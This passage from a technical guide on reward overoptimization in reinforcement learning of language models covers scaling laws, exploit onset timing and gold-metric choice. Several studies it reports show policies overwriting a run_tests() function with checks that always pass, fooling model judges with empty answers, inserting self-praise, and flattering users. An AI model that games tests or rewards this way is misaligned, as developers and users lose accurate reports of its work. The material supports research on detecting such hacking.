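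These peaks are measured in steps, and larger policies may simply have covered more distance per step, as Choi and colleagues found in their GRPO-style training. The paper also plots gold scores against KL divergence, but these plots can't confirm this because some of the recorded values are negative, which a true KL divergence never is, and the authors could not fully reconstruct how the values had been processed. The two findings are compatible, since policy size could leave the distance at the peak unchanged and still alter the number of steps needed to reach it. When planning a run, it makes sense to remeasure the peak if the policy size has changed.

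### Refreshing the reward model during training

Some developers collect new preference data during training and periodically retrain the reward model on it. Gao and colleagues extended their law to this case by assuming that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances covered in each round add up. If k rounds each cover a distance of d/k, the gold score is

R = d(a − b log d + b log k).

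Setting the slope to zero shows that with k rounds, the peak is k times as far away and k times as high as with a single fixed reward model. Under these assumptions, a test of a four-round method would need to cover four times the distance to be equally demanding. The authors expected the formula to fail when the rounds become very short, because the original law does not hold at small distances. The formula also assumes that each new reward model is as reliable around the current policy as the first one was around the starting policy. The fourfold distance is therefore an estimate for planning, and the tester still has to look for the peak.

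### Data limits the useful KL budget

The laws above describe what happened for particular reward models. They don't explain how much optimization a given amount of preference data can support. A theoretical result from September 2026 addresses this. If M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the KL divergence in nats, the largest attainable gain in gold score grows roughly as

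√min(log M, K).

The reasoning treats optimization as choosing the best item from a random sample. Suppose the gold scores of possible responses to a prompt are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. When n is large, the best of n draws is on average about σ√(2 log n) above the mean. Best-of-n has a KL divergence of about K = log n nats from the starting policy, so its gain is about σ√(2K). No policy within K nats of the starting policy can gain more than σ√(2K).

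The number of comparisons also limits the gain. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses and, in this simplified setting, carry no information about any others, so the policy can't do better than finding the best of those 2M. That limits the gain to roughly σ√(2 log 2M). Once K exceeds about log M, the policy can gain nothing more from the comparisons.

The useful budget therefore grows very slowly with the number of comparisons, from about 6.9 nats for 1,000 to 13.8 nats for a million. This thousandfold increase in data doubles the budget and raises the attainable gain by only 41%.

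Experiments accompanying the theory used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. The researchers trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons of responses from a 4-billion-parameter model. They then evaluated each proxy on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses per prompt. For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold score at any n up to 8,192 and examined how that maximum grew with M.

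With noise-free labels, √log M explained 97% to 99% of the variation across the three proxy sizes. For the smallest proxy it explained 99.2%, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M itself. This is good evidence that returns to more data diminish quickly, but much weaker evidence for the square root, because plain log M explained 99.0% in the same experiment and fit slightly better than √log M when that proxy's labels were noisy. The two functions have almost the same shape over this range of M. The fit begins at 600 comparisons, which suggests that the threshold of about 2,000 found with GPT-3 models is not universal.

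None of these experiments trained a policy. Besides best-of-n, the researchers reweighted the same 8,192 responses so that those with high proxy scores counted for more. This imitates the ideal result of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, but it can't produce a response that the starting policy didn't already give. Because the responses start with equal weights, reweighting them also can't produce a KL divergence above log 8,192, or 9.0 nats. Policies trained with PPO often go much further. Most of the PPO runs by Coste and colleagues ended at up to 150 nats, although their method of estimating KL divergence is accurate only for small changes.

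The recorded maxima also need care, because the theory does not settle whether the peak for the largest datasets lay below n = 8,192, the end of the tested range. The usual formula converts that n to 8.0 nats. With 300,000 comparisons, the theoretical upper limit keeps rising until about log 600,000, or 13.3 nats, well outside the range. The theory also includes a strategy that is guaranteed to work, which uses the comparisons to rank every pair in a small set of responses. Its gain levels off at about half that value, 6.7 nats, just inside the range.

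The highest score in a limited range is a peak only if the score falls before the range ends. Where a curve was still rising at n = 8,192, the recorded maximum is too low, and the fit would understate the benefit of more data. The experiments support a slow rise in attainable quality, but they don't locate the peak for large M. For the smallest dataset, with 600 comparisons, even the upper limit stops rising at 7.1 nats, which is within the tested range.

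### Why attainable quality levels off while measured quality falls

A bound that levels off is compatible with a gold score that peaks and declines. The bound describes the best policy available within K nats, and raising K can't make the best available policy worse, because every policy allowed under the smaller budget is still allowed under the larger one. A training run, however, keeps optimizing the proxy even when that lowers the gold score.

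The theory also assumes an ideal proxy that gives each response its expected gold score given the comparisons. Optimizing such a proxy can't lower the gold score on average, because any expected gain in the proxy score is matched by the gold score. Real reward models score some responses inaccurately, and optimization selects the ones they score too highly. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) combines a limit on improvement that depends on KL divergence with a decline in the gold score caused by the proxy's overestimates.

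*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for a softer form of best-of-n, which favours responses with high proxy scores without always choosing the top one. In its analysis, stronger selection increases both the possible gain in true reward and the error from using a proxy. An intermediate strength gives the best balance unless the proxy is perfect, in which case stronger selection is always better.

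For best-of-n, a tester can use log M, where M is the number of comparisons, as a rough estimate of where optimization stops being useful. With 90,000 comparisons, this gives 11.4 nats, or d = 3.4, which is more than best-of-60,000 uses. The estimate doesn't apply to the peak in reinforcement learning, which uses far more KL for the same improvement. A PPO run at 11.4 nats may be well short of its peak, so the tester still has to find the peak by measuring the gold score.

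### Where the smooth law may fail

The reinforcement learning law cannot be right close to the starting policy. As d approaches zero, −log d grows without limit, and so does the predicted gain per unit of distance. But when gold scores are normally distributed, the gain cannot exceed σ√(2K), which equals 1.41σd, so the gain per unit of distance cannot exceed 1.41σ. To fix this, Gao and colleagues tried replacing log d with log(1 + d), but that predicts results at large distances much less well. They also tried a power of d, which needs an extra coefficient, and the best fits used small powers that closely resemble a logarithm. They kept the simpler log d formula because it works better at the distances where overoptimization occurs. A tester should not fit it to the first few checkpoints alone.

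The formula has no established derivation. In an online post about the work, Gao and colleagues wrote that simple functions fit surprisingly well and that they suspected deeper theoretical reasons for this. They chose KL divergence mostly because earlier research used it. The coefficients came from one family of models, one kind of prompt and mostly default PPO settings, so the exact percentages past the peak may differ in other setups even if the general shape is the same.

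Coste and colleagues reproduced that general shape with both best-of-n and PPO. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) found the same rise and fall with a different family of models, using a 1.3-billion-parameter proxy, a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model and 15 passes of PPO training. Researchers have also fitted similar laws to methods that train on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Most of this evidence still relies on a reward model as the gold metric.

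The most important limit is that Gao and colleagues did not expect their experiments to capture policies manipulating the proxy, because their models were not capable enough. They warned that the laws might break down for more capable models, possibly through abrupt changes in behaviour. Going to twice the distance of the best checkpoint cannot rule out an exploit that spreads suddenly, such as the test rewriting described earlier, because the gold score may still be rising smoothly when the policy first discovers it.

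## How long to wait for an exploit that appears suddenly

Earlier scores give little warning of an exploit that spreads suddenly. The policy first has to produce the exploit by chance, and training then has to make it common. Either stage can take most of a run, so a tester has to allow time for both.

Early evidence of abrupt change came from simulations rather than language models. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) tested nine flawed rewards in simulations of traffic, pandemic policy, blood glucose control and an Atari game. As policies became more capable, the true reward fell for five of the nine, and sharply for four of those five. In one traffic task, the reward was the cars' average speed, although the real aim was a short commute. Small networks learned to merge a car onto the highway, but larger ones stopped it on the ramp, which kept highway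 traffic fast and left the car's passengers stuck.

These sharp changes appeared as the networks got larger, not as training continued. Pan and colleagues varied the length of training only in the Atari game, where the true reward rose at first and then fell. Their work showed that behaviour can change abruptly, but not how many training steps a tester should wait.

### A loophole in programming problems

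An openly available environment makes it easy to reproduce sudden exploitation in a language model. The policy is Qwen3-4B, and the tasks are medium and hard programming problems from LeetCode. Each prompt mentions that a function called run_tests() will evaluate the solution, but doesn't show its code. If the policy's answer defines its own run_tests(), that version replaces the real one. An answer earns 0.5 points for its format and 3 more if the tests raise no error, so a test function that checks nothing earns full marks.

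Before training, Qwen3-4B exploited the loophole or tried to in 0.09% of responses. Training used 256 rollouts per step, 16 for each prompt. In every run, exploiting rollouts began to outnumber correct ones after about 80 to 100 steps of training. A 50-step test would probably have shown few exploits.

After 200 steps, the policy exploited the loophole in about 79% of its answers to evaluation problems. In another 14%, it solved the problem but still replaced the tests. The evaluation prompts used different names for the test function, so the policy had not just memorized one name. Some of its test functions returned immediately, some printed results without comparing them with the right answers, and others checked only a few easy cases.

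### From one rollout to most of them

Training can reinforce an exploit only after the policy has sampled it. GRPO then compares that rollout's reward with the rewards of the other rollouts for the same prompt. It subtracts the group's average reward from each rollout's reward and divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The result is the rollout's advantage, which sets how strongly the update makes that response more or less likely.

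Suppose that 15 of the 16 rollouts for a LeetCode problem fail and earn 0.5 points, while one replaces the tests and earns 3.5:

average reward = (15 × 0.5 + 3.5)/16 = 0.6875

standard deviation = 0.726

advantage of the exploit = (3.5 − 0.6875)/0.726 = 3.87

advantage of each failed attempt = (0.5 − 0.6875)/0.726 = −0.26

The update reinforces the exploit 15 times as strongly as it discourages each failed attempt. If every rollout on the other prompts in the batch fails, those prompts contribute nothing to the update, and this one exploit determines its direction.

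Honest solutions weaken the effect because they earn the same reward. If a share q of the group receives full marks, the advantage of each successful rollout is √((1 − q)/q):

| Honest solutions among the other 15 rollouts | Advantage of the exploit |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.87 |
| 3 | 1.73 |
| 7 | 1.00 |
| 11 | 0.58 |
| 15 | 0 |

The update changes weights that the policy uses for every prompt. A correct solution to one problem rarely solves the next, but a test function that checks nothing works on all of them. Reinforcing this exploit on one prompt can therefore make it more likely on others. More rollouts then contain the exploit, so later updates reinforce it more often.

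Even steady exponential growth looks sudden. If an exploit starts in 0.1% of rollouts and doubles every ten steps, it appears in only 13% of them after 70 steps, but in more than half after 90. Growth then has to slow, because most rollouts in each group contain the exploit, which shrinks its advantage.

### How long until the first exploit

A simple model gives the waiting time for the first exploit. Suppose that each rollout contains it with probability p, independently of the others. With N rollouts per step, the chance that a step contains at least one exploit is

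1 − (1 − p)^N,

and the chance that a run of T steps contains none is

(1 − p)^(NT), or about exp(−pNT).

At 256 rollouts per step and a 1 in 100,000 chance of the exploit in each rollout, the exploit appears in about 0.26% of steps, and the average wait is 391 steps. A 200-step run produces 51,200 rollouts, and 60% of such runs never sample the exploit, so they can't reinforce it however flawed the reward is.

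| Exploit probability | Steps containing it | 200-step runs that never sample it | Steps needed for a 95% chance of sampling it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 23% | almost none | 12 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2.5% | 0.6% | 117 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.26% | 60% | 1,170 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.026% | 95% | 11,700 |

In this model, five 200-step runs are as likely to sample the exploit as one 1,000-step run. The long run is still the better test for a rare exploit, because it leaves more time for the exploit to spread after it appears.

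A tester can estimate p by sampling the starting policy, but if exploits are rare, a modest sample will often contain none. If n independent responses contain no exploit, the rule of three gives an upper limit on p of 3/n with 95% confidence. The 3 comes from setting the chance of seeing no exploits, (1 − p)^n, equal to 0.05, whose natural logarithm is about −3.

*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) used samples of 4,000 responses, so an exploit missing from all of them has a probability below 0.00075. This is weak assurance for a training run. At 256 rollouts per step, an exploit just below that limit would appear about once every five steps. To show that a 200-step run has at most a 5% chance of sampling an exploit, a tester would need about 3 million responses without one, or 60 times as many as the run produces.

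Even a very large sample can leave the exploit rate on individual prompts uncertain. Deng and colleagues drew 1,024 responses from the starting policy to each of 992 problems for their LeetCode experiments, about a million in total. If none of the responses to one problem contained an exploit, the exploit's rate on that problem could still be as high as 0.3%. The rule also gives no limit on the rate of an exploit that the detector misses, because the tester can't count it.

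### Why one exploit is usually not enough

The first exploit can appear long before onset. In the LeetCode environment, a starting rate of 0.09% means about one attempt every four steps. Some attempts would have failed, but most of the 80 to 100 steps probably went into making the exploit common rather than finding it.

Lyu and colleagues measured how many times an exploit must be rewarded before it becomes visible. They trained a policy with 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics problems, using language models as judges. These judges sometimes accept worthless answers, such as a single opening brace or the words "Thought process:". For 14 kinds of worthless answer, the researchers measured how often the policy produced it and how often the judge accepted it. The product of these two rates and the 256 rollouts per step is the expected number of rewarded exploits per step, which they call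 exposure.

The original policy gave exploit answers in only 19 of 174,760 responses, so the researchers first raised the rates by fine-tuning it on data that included a chosen share of each exploit. They defined onset as a rate at least 5 percentage points above the starting rate in two consecutive evaluations. Of the 36 main runs, each 300 steps long, 12 reached onset. In all 12, the exploit with the highest exposure spread first. The judge's acceptance rate alone identified that exploit in 6 runs, and the policy's sampling rate alone in 2.

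Doubling the exposure roughly halved the time to onset. The fitted relation is close to

onset step = 281/exposure,

so an exploit that earns four rewards per step at the start should reach onset near step 70. Before onset, the policy had collected between 234 and 804 rewards for the exploit. A few were not enough. In one run without the added fine-tuning data, the policy gave 5 of these answers in 76,800 rollouts, and none of them spread.

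The researchers also recorded predictions for six new runs in which planted exploits made up only 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning data. All six onsets fell within the predicted ranges, but they came early, at 62% to 73% of the central estimates, because the policy collected rewards faster than in the earlier runs.

These numbers depend on the training recipe, so a tester can't apply an exposure threshold from one recipe to another. In the main runs, no exploit with a starting exposure below 1.92 reached onset, but the LeetCode exploit spread from about 0.2 attempts per step. The LeetCode runs used a learning rate of 7 × 10⁻⁵, compared with 10⁻⁶ in the main runs, so each reward may have changed the policy more. However, the LeetCode runs also trained only small matrices added to the model, which makes the two learning rates hard to compare.

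The experiments also support the point about competition within a group. In one run, a fake system message seemed likely to spread first, but the judge accepted it only 30% of the time, barely more than the 26% for the starting policy's answers overall, and it stayed rare. Exploits also spread more often on hard problems, where an accepted response had an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0, compared with 0.7 to 0.8 on easy ones. In 7 of 12 matched pairs of runs, an exploit spread only on the hard problems, and the reverse never happened. The two sets of problems came from different mixes of sources, so difficulty may not be the whole explanation.

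In several runs, a later exploit that the judge accepted more often replaced the first, in one case 130 steps after the first onset. A tester who stops at the first onset may therefore fix a loophole that a more rewarding one would have replaced in a longer run.

### Planted exploits of different rarity

Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) describes a cheaper way to study rare exploits. The company, which provides tools for training models, asked Llama 3.2 1B, a model with 1 billion parameters, to write stories about an ancient forest. The training reward secretly favoured one word, and a separate run tested each word. With 128 responses per step, its starting rate gives the number of times it should appear in the first step:

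| Rewarded word | Starting rate | Expected responses with the word per step | Steps until half of responses contain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.16% | 0.2 | over 100 (47.7% at step 100) |
| copper | 0.31% | 0.4 | 45 |
| ocean | 0.47% | 0.6 | 44 |
| midnight | 1.56% | 2 | 18 |
| forgotten | 7.81% | 10 | 11 |
| whisper | 83.59% | 107 | 0 |

Prime Intellect concludes that there is no "rarity floor", meaning that rarity slows the spread of an exploit but does not prevent it. The experiments support this for words that appear at least once every few steps. For much rarer exploits, the length of the run limits, in practice, how rare an exploit can be and still be found. At a probability of 1 in 100,000, about 88% of these 100-step runs would never sample the word.

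The lowest starting rates are also uncertain. They equal one, two and three occurrences in 640 responses, so they may be based on very few examples. If "Tuesday" appeared only once, its true rate could be from about 0.004% to 0.9%. The word may have taken longer than "copper" because it was much rarer than its listed rate, or because it fits badly into a story about a forest.

In a second set of experiments, the model wrote about the benefits of exercise under formatting rules, and the hidden reward favoured the word "silver". When a response had to satisfy every rule to earn any visible reward, it almost always failed, and "silver" appeared in half of responses at step 38. When the visible task was so easy that every response earned full marks, "silver" took 47 to 51 steps to reach that level. When responses could earn partial credit for satisfying some of the rules, it took until step 58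 with all the rules and step 77 with seven of them. The exploit spread most slowly when the model could still improve its score by doing the visible task better.

Easy problems protected against exploitation in the experiments by Lyu and colleagues but not here, probably because the two exploits are rewarded differently. A worthless answer that fools a judge gets the same reward as a correct one, so it has no advantage when every other rollout is correct. The word "silver" adds to the visible reward, so a response containing it still has an advantage when every response completes the task. A tester choosing the difficulty of the training problems therefore needs to know whether the exploit substitutes for doing the task or adds to the reward for doing it.

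Attempts to block the exploit sometimes made it spread faster. One added rule banned words containing the letter "v", including "silver", but it also made the visible task harder, so using the hidden word was the easier way to gain reward. With an instruction not to write about metals, the exploit appeared at step 41 instead of step 64 in one model, and at step 53 instead of step 66 in another with 3 billion parameters. Prime Intellect reports only one onset per model for each condition, so some of the difference may be chance.

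### How the probability changes during training

The waiting-time model assumes that p stays fixed until the exploit appears, but updates that reinforce honest work also change p. The exploit may become rarer as the policy learns to solve the problems, or more common if it resembles something that already earns reward. If the policy's responses become less varied, a rare exploit may disappear from them.

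In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) found a case in which exploit attempts became less common before they became dominant. Wu and Tang trained two models, with 3 and 4 billion parameters, on LeetCode problems where an answer could replace the test function. In the first ten steps, many answers replaced it, but most of the replacements contained real checks that the models' own solutions failed. The models then mostly tried to solve the problems honestly until about step 25. After that they returned to replacing the tests, now with print statements that could not fail, and the exploit soon dominated. Both models followed this pattern with five different seeds. A run stopped at step 20 would have suggested that training was removing the exploit.

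Wu and Tang also limited how many correct rollouts could contribute to each update. Lowering the limit from 50 to 10 made the exploit return sooner. When the problems were easier and there was no limit, the 4-billion-parameter model kept solving them without the exploit throughout the run, but the smaller model still returned to exploiting.

The type of exploit can also change the waiting time several-fold. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B with a judge that gave a bonus for one planted feature, such as certain words or praise for the answer itself. They defined onset using both the size of the bonus and the feature's frequency in high-scoring answers. Onset came at step 68 for blessing phrases in medical answers, but not until step 478 for self-praise in an instruction-following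 task. Two of the eight combinations of task and feature never reached onset, which the researchers attribute to the rarity of those features and too few training steps. A 300-step test would have caught only three of the six exploits that eventually spread.

Features that were more common in good answers than in bad ones tended to spread earlier, probably because training on the real task reinforced them too. After onset, features that were harder to produce spread more slowly. When the researchers asked the model directly for each feature, it produced the required format only 66% of the time and the others at least 95% of the time. In training, that format took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of the high-scoring answers, while the other features typically gained at least 40 percentage points within 100 steps of onset. A tester watching for a sudden jump could miss an exploit that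 spreads as slowly as the format did.

### Predicting onset from the whole recipe

Deng and colleagues set out to predict onset without running the full training. Their 325 runs across 33 recipes contain more than 19 million rollouts and took about 9,000 GPU-hours. They trained versions of Qwen3 with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. In 305 runs, the policy could replace the test function as described above. In the other 20, the prompt included example tests, and the policy could pass them by writing the expected answers into its code.

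They date onset to the point where half of rollouts count as exploits. For replaced test functions, they counted failed attempts and correct solutions with weakened tests, so onset comes earlier than it would if they had counted only incorrect programs that earned full marks.

A higher starting rate did not always mean an earlier onset. In one comparison, the policy that exploited more often before training took much longer to exploit in half of its rollouts. This is compatible with the results of Lyu and colleagues, who compared different exploits under nearly the same recipe. Two policies can also differ in how often they solve problems honestly and how quickly training changes them. The starting rate helps rank exploits within a run, but it isn't enough to compare recipes.

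Increasing the number of rollouts per prompt, up to 64, could make onset come at an earlier step, probably because a larger sample is more likely to contain a rare exploit. With 16 prompts per step, 64 rollouts per prompt make 1,024 rollouts per step, four times the usual number. Under the waiting-time model, onset would then take a quarter as many steps but the same total number of rollouts, so a tester should report both.

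Putting easy problems first, a common practice, also led to earlier onset than many other prompt orders. Deng and colleagues suggest this is because the hard problems are then grouped at the end, where few honest solutions compete with the exploit.

The SimHack simulator represents the policy as a table that gives the probability of a correct answer, an exploit or anything else for each prompt. At each simulated step, it draws rollouts from the table, compares their rewards within each group as GRPO does, and adjusts the probabilities for every prompt. It uses data from real runs to estimate how reinforcing an exploit on one prompt affects other prompts. Repeating the simulation gives a range of possible onset times for a training recipe.

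The researchers fitted the simulator to ten runs of the 0.6-billion-parameter model and used it to predict the median onset for eight recipes on the larger model. They had ten real runs of each recipe, which they repeatedly split at random into two groups of five. They then tested how well the simulator and one group each predicted the other group's median onset. The simulator was off by 11.3% on average, compared with 23.5% for the five real runs. It also ranked the recipes better, with a rank correlation of 0.85 compared with 0.67.

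Both methods have zero error on one recipe, which had a lower learning rate. Its runs probably never reached onset, which made them trivial to predict, because Deng and colleagues score such runs as though onset came at the last step. Without that recipe, the simulator is still more accurate, with an average error of 12.9% against 26.9% for the real runs. It was barely better than the real runs at predicting the step by which a fifth of runs had reached onset, with a loss of 0.079 against 0.083. That early step is more useful than the median to a developer who wants to stop before exploitation begins.

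Deng and colleagues then used the simulator to choose four hand-designed prompt orders and trained with them. The loophole was still there, but onset came 96.6% later on average than with four ordinary orders, so training could run nearly twice as long before half of rollouts contained the exploit. The share of honest correct answers before onset was also 4.7% higher in relative terms.

Both loopholes used the same pool of LeetCode problems, all eight recipes in the main test used the replaceable test function, and the largest policy had only 4 billion parameters. The simulator also needs earlier runs in which a detector has labelled the exploits, so it can help a developer decide how long to train with a known loophole, but it can't estimate the wait for an exploit that nobody has identified.

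### When training does not produce the exploit

If a run ends without exploitation, the tester can raise the exploit's starting rate and try again. In Khalifa and colleagues' arithmetic environment, fine-tuning on data with about 1.2% cheating was enough to make several models exploit the reward. However, Llama 3.1 8B never learned the exploit, and Llama 3.2 3B used it in fewer than 20% of rollouts.

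The researchers then tested higher shares of cheating in a fixed set of 2,000 examples. With 5%, 10% or 20%, Llama 3.2 3B eventually exploited the reward in about 80% of rollouts, and the larger shares only made it start sooner. It had therefore resisted earlier because it rarely produced the exploit at the start. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model levelled off at about 19% with the smallest share and around half with the larger ones, so its starting rate affected how often it eventually exploited the reward as well as when it began.

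When the researchers removed every cheating example before fine-tuning Qwen2.5 7B, exploitation stayed near zero for the entire reinforcement learning run. This confirms that the examples mattered, but it doesn't show that the model would never find the loophole without them. Planted examples can also change which exploit appears. After fine-tuning with the cheating examples, the 7B model rewrote the test, as many of the examples had done. Qwen2.5 3B, which learned to exploit the reward without any examples, changed the target number instead. A run with planted examples can show that the reward reinforces an exploit once the model produces it, but not how long a model without them would take to find that exploit or whether it would find another one first.

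EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports a larger failure to produce exploitation. The group built about 750 programming problems with 26 types of exploit, and trained Qwen 3 models, mainly with 8 and 14 billion parameters. They varied the training settings, the mix of exploits and the number of attempts per problem. The models learned the exploits very slowly or not at all unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. In one run, the gap between the flawed and secure tests grew about five times more slowly than the reward. Part of that gap came from genuine but faulty solutions that passed because the tests were incomplete.

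The models could exploit the tests when asked, so inability doesn't explain the result. EleutherAI suspects that Qwen 3 models do not readily apply an exploit from one problem to others. It tested this by fine-tuning models on 13 types of exploit and evaluating them on 13 others. When the prompt asked for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, each found about 35% of them. Without that request, GPT-OSS exploited the tests in about a quarter of cases, while Qwen did so in fewer than 5%.

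The design of the problems may also have slowed the spread. In the LeetCode environment, one exploit works on every problem, so rewarding it on one problem can reinforce it for all the others. Here, 26 types of exploit are divided among 750 problems, an average of about 29 problems per type. Reinforcing one type may do little to reinforce the others, especially in a model that does not generalize easily between exploits.

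The failed runs are good evidence that Qwen3 was slow to exploit this set of problems under the recipes EleutherAI tried, but weak evidence that it resists learning exploits in general, because the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 learned to replace the LeetCode tests within about 100 steps. To interpret such a result, a tester needs to know how often the starting policy produced each exploit, how many rollouts the run included on problems where that exploit worked, and whether the same recipe would have amplified a planted exploit.

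## Choosing the gold metric

A long run with frequent checkpoints will still miss an exploit that the gold metric can't detect. In their experiments with planted judge preferences, Wang and colleagues trained an instruction-following policy with a bonus for self-praise. Its score on IFBench, where programs check whether responses obey the instructions, fell from 31.7 to 23.7. Its score on Arena-Hard, where a language model compares responses in pairs, rose slightly from 10.3 to 10.5, while a policy trained without the bonus scored 8.5. A tester who used only Arena-Hard would have seen no harm. The researchers suspect that Arena-Hard's judge favours the habits the policy had learned.

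The choice of comparison policy matters too. Another policy earned a bonus for blessing phrases in medical answers. It scored 43.2 on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, up from 42.8 before training. The same training without the bonus reached 47.4, so the exploited run missed about nine tenths of the available improvement. Comparing it only with the policy before training would hide that loss. Each setting had only one run, so the 0.4-point gain means little, though the 4.2-point gap is harder to dismiss.

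### Errors that both scores share

A gold metric can fail because it makes some of the same mistakes as the proxy. Write each score as true quality plus two errors:

proxy = Q + S + U

gold = Q + S + V

Q is true quality, S is the error that the proxy and the gold metric share, U is the proxy's own error, and V is the gold metric's own error.

Suppose the proxy and the gold metric are both judge models that score confident-sounding answers 8 points too high. At the start, the policy's true quality is 50 and both scores are correct. Training then makes every answer sound confident and changes nothing else. Both scores rise to 58, while true quality stays at 50. The gap between the scores, U − V, stays at zero because the shared error cancels out.

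| What changes during training | Proxy reward | Gold metric | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality rises by 8 | +8 | +8 | +8 |
| The proxy's own error rises by 8 | +8 | 0 | 0 |
| The shared error rises by 8 | +8 | +8 | 0 |
| The shared error rises by 8 and quality falls by 5 | +3 | +3 | −5 |

The two curves look the same whether quality or the shared error has risen. More checkpoints and longer runs don't help separate these cases, because they only trace those curves more precisely.

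Optimization usually raises several terms at once. Suppose Q, S and U are independent and normally distributed across responses, with equal variances, and best-of-n raises the proxy by 3 points. Each term contributes 1 point on average, so the gold metric rises by 2 points, twice the true gain. More generally, the gold metric overstates the true gain by a factor of 1 + Var(S)/Var(Q). The toy model from Gao and colleagues, described at the start, has no shared error, so its gold score is correct by definition.

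Shared error also makes the proxy and the gold metric agree more closely. If V has the same variance as the other terms, their correlation is 0.67, compared with 0.5 without the shared error. So a close match with the proxy is not evidence that a gold metric is good.

Length is a likely source of error shared by the training reward and the gold metric. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) found that a reward based only on response length reproduced most of the improvement from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The longer answers may have been better, but the evaluation may also have scored them higher just for being longer.

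The flattering GPT-4o update, described earlier, fits the same pattern, because part of its reward and the trial before its release both relied on users' approval. OpenAI acknowledges that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. It first explained, in a statement quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that the update had focused too much on short-term feedback. The trial used new conversations, but users judged them in much the same way as in the training feedback, so it was weak evidence that the model did not flatter them.

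### Comparing the options

No gold metric is free of error, so a tester needs one whose errors differ from the proxy's:

| Gold metric | Independence from the proxy | Sensitivity | Noise | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger reward model | Low if both models learned from similar data | Registers small changes in average score | Low | Low |
| Hidden tests or exact answers | High for wrong results, low for faults that neither set of tests covers | High with many tests and partial credit | Low | Low once the tests exist |
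| Model judge | Varies with the model, its instructions and any reference answer | Broad, but weak on persuasive errors | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| Human raters | Low if the proxy learned from similar ratings, higher for experts with enough time | Broad, but weak on errors that take time to check | High | High |
| Detector for one exploit | High if it ignores the proxy score | High for that exploit, none for others | Varies widely between detectors | Low |

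Hidden tests or exact answers are usually the best choice when the task has a checkable result. For open-ended tasks, the tester usually has to combine a fast measure that scores every checkpoint with a slower one that checks a sample.

### Reward models and simulated raters

A larger reward model is a convenient gold metric because it scores thousands of responses cheaply and consistently. Its main weakness, which Gao and colleagues acknowledged in their own design, is that it may share the proxy's mistakes and differ from what people want. If both models learned to prefer a confident tone, making the gold model larger won't necessarily remove that preference.

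Consistent raters can also hide overoptimization, as Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) found in *AlpacaFarm*, a system that uses language models to imitate human raters. They trained reward models on three sets of preferences, optimized policies against each, and measured how often raters of the same kind preferred the policies' outputs to those of a fixed reference model. The first set came from people, the second from a single GPT-4 prompt, and the third from 13 simulated raters built from different models and prompts, with 25% of their choices reversed at random.

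With human preferences, the policies improved and then got worse as optimization continued. The 13 noisy raters reproduced this pattern, but the single GPT-4 prompt showed no decline. It also rated best-of-1024 well above PPO. Human raters preferred PPO, which beat the reference model 55.1% of the time, compared with 50.7% for best-of-1024. Yet GPT-4 agreed with the majority of three human raters roughly two thirds of the time, about as often as another person did. It was more consistent than people, differing from its own majority verdict about 10% of the time, compared with 35% for people.

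The noise mattered mainly because it made the reward model worse. The researchers did not reverse any choices when they scored the policies trained on the noisy preferences, so a noisy gold metric did not cause the decline. A follow-up suggested that reversed labels alone could cause overoptimization, though the effect was strongest when the researchers also used all 13 raters. Coste and colleagues saw a similar effect when they added 25% label noise.

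The lack of a decline with GPT-4 was also partly real. The policy trained on GPT-4's preferences won 50% of human comparisons with the reference model, while the one trained on noisy simulated preferences won only 43%, about the same as before training. Consistent labels had produced a better policy, but a tester relying on them would have misjudged how far training on human preferences could safely go. A simulated test should therefore match both the raters' average opinion and the errors in the real training labels.

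Ranking finished models well is also not enough to validate a gold metric. Simulated and human rankings of the methods and existing models in AlpacaFarm had a correlation of 0.98, but the comparison included very weak and very strong models, which are easy to put in order. Checkpoints from one run are much closer in quality, and later ones may differ from earlier ones mainly in the features that the reward favours.

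### Hidden tests and exact answers

For code, the tester can hold back some tests and use them only for evaluation. The policy can't write their expected outputs into its program, and a program that handles only the easiest cases will probably fail these tests.

Hidden tests that run the same way as the visible tests can miss the same exploits. If a program returns an object that counts as equal to anything, it may pass hidden tests that use an ordinary equality check. If the hidden tests run in the same environment as the program, it can also pass them by replacing a test function. The tester should run the hidden tests in a separate process that the policy's code cannot modify, and check the type of the output as well as its value. Adding more tests of the same kind won't reveal unreadable or insecure code.

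A gold metric that scores each program only as right or wrong can miss a decline in quality. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained a model on programming problems with an average of 34 tests each. The reward required a program to pass only the two easiest tests, while the gold metric required it to pass all of them. In one of their examples, the programs from before and after training were both wrong and so had the same gold score, but the earlier program passed 58.3% of the tests and the later one only 26.8%. Recording the share of tests passed, as well as the share of fully correct programs, would have revealed this decline.

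In mathematics, an exact-answer check catches wrong final answers, but it gives full marks to a correct guess with invented reasoning. If the reward is already this check, running it on new problems measures whether the skill generalizes, but it doesn't provide an independent gold metric.

### Model judges

A model judge can assess open-ended work, but its own preferences are hard to separate from quality. Wang and colleagues get around this by planting a known preference. In their environment, CHERRL, a clean judge scores each response against a rubric, and a biased judge checks for one chosen feature. The proxy reward is

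proxy = clean score + 0.5 × b,

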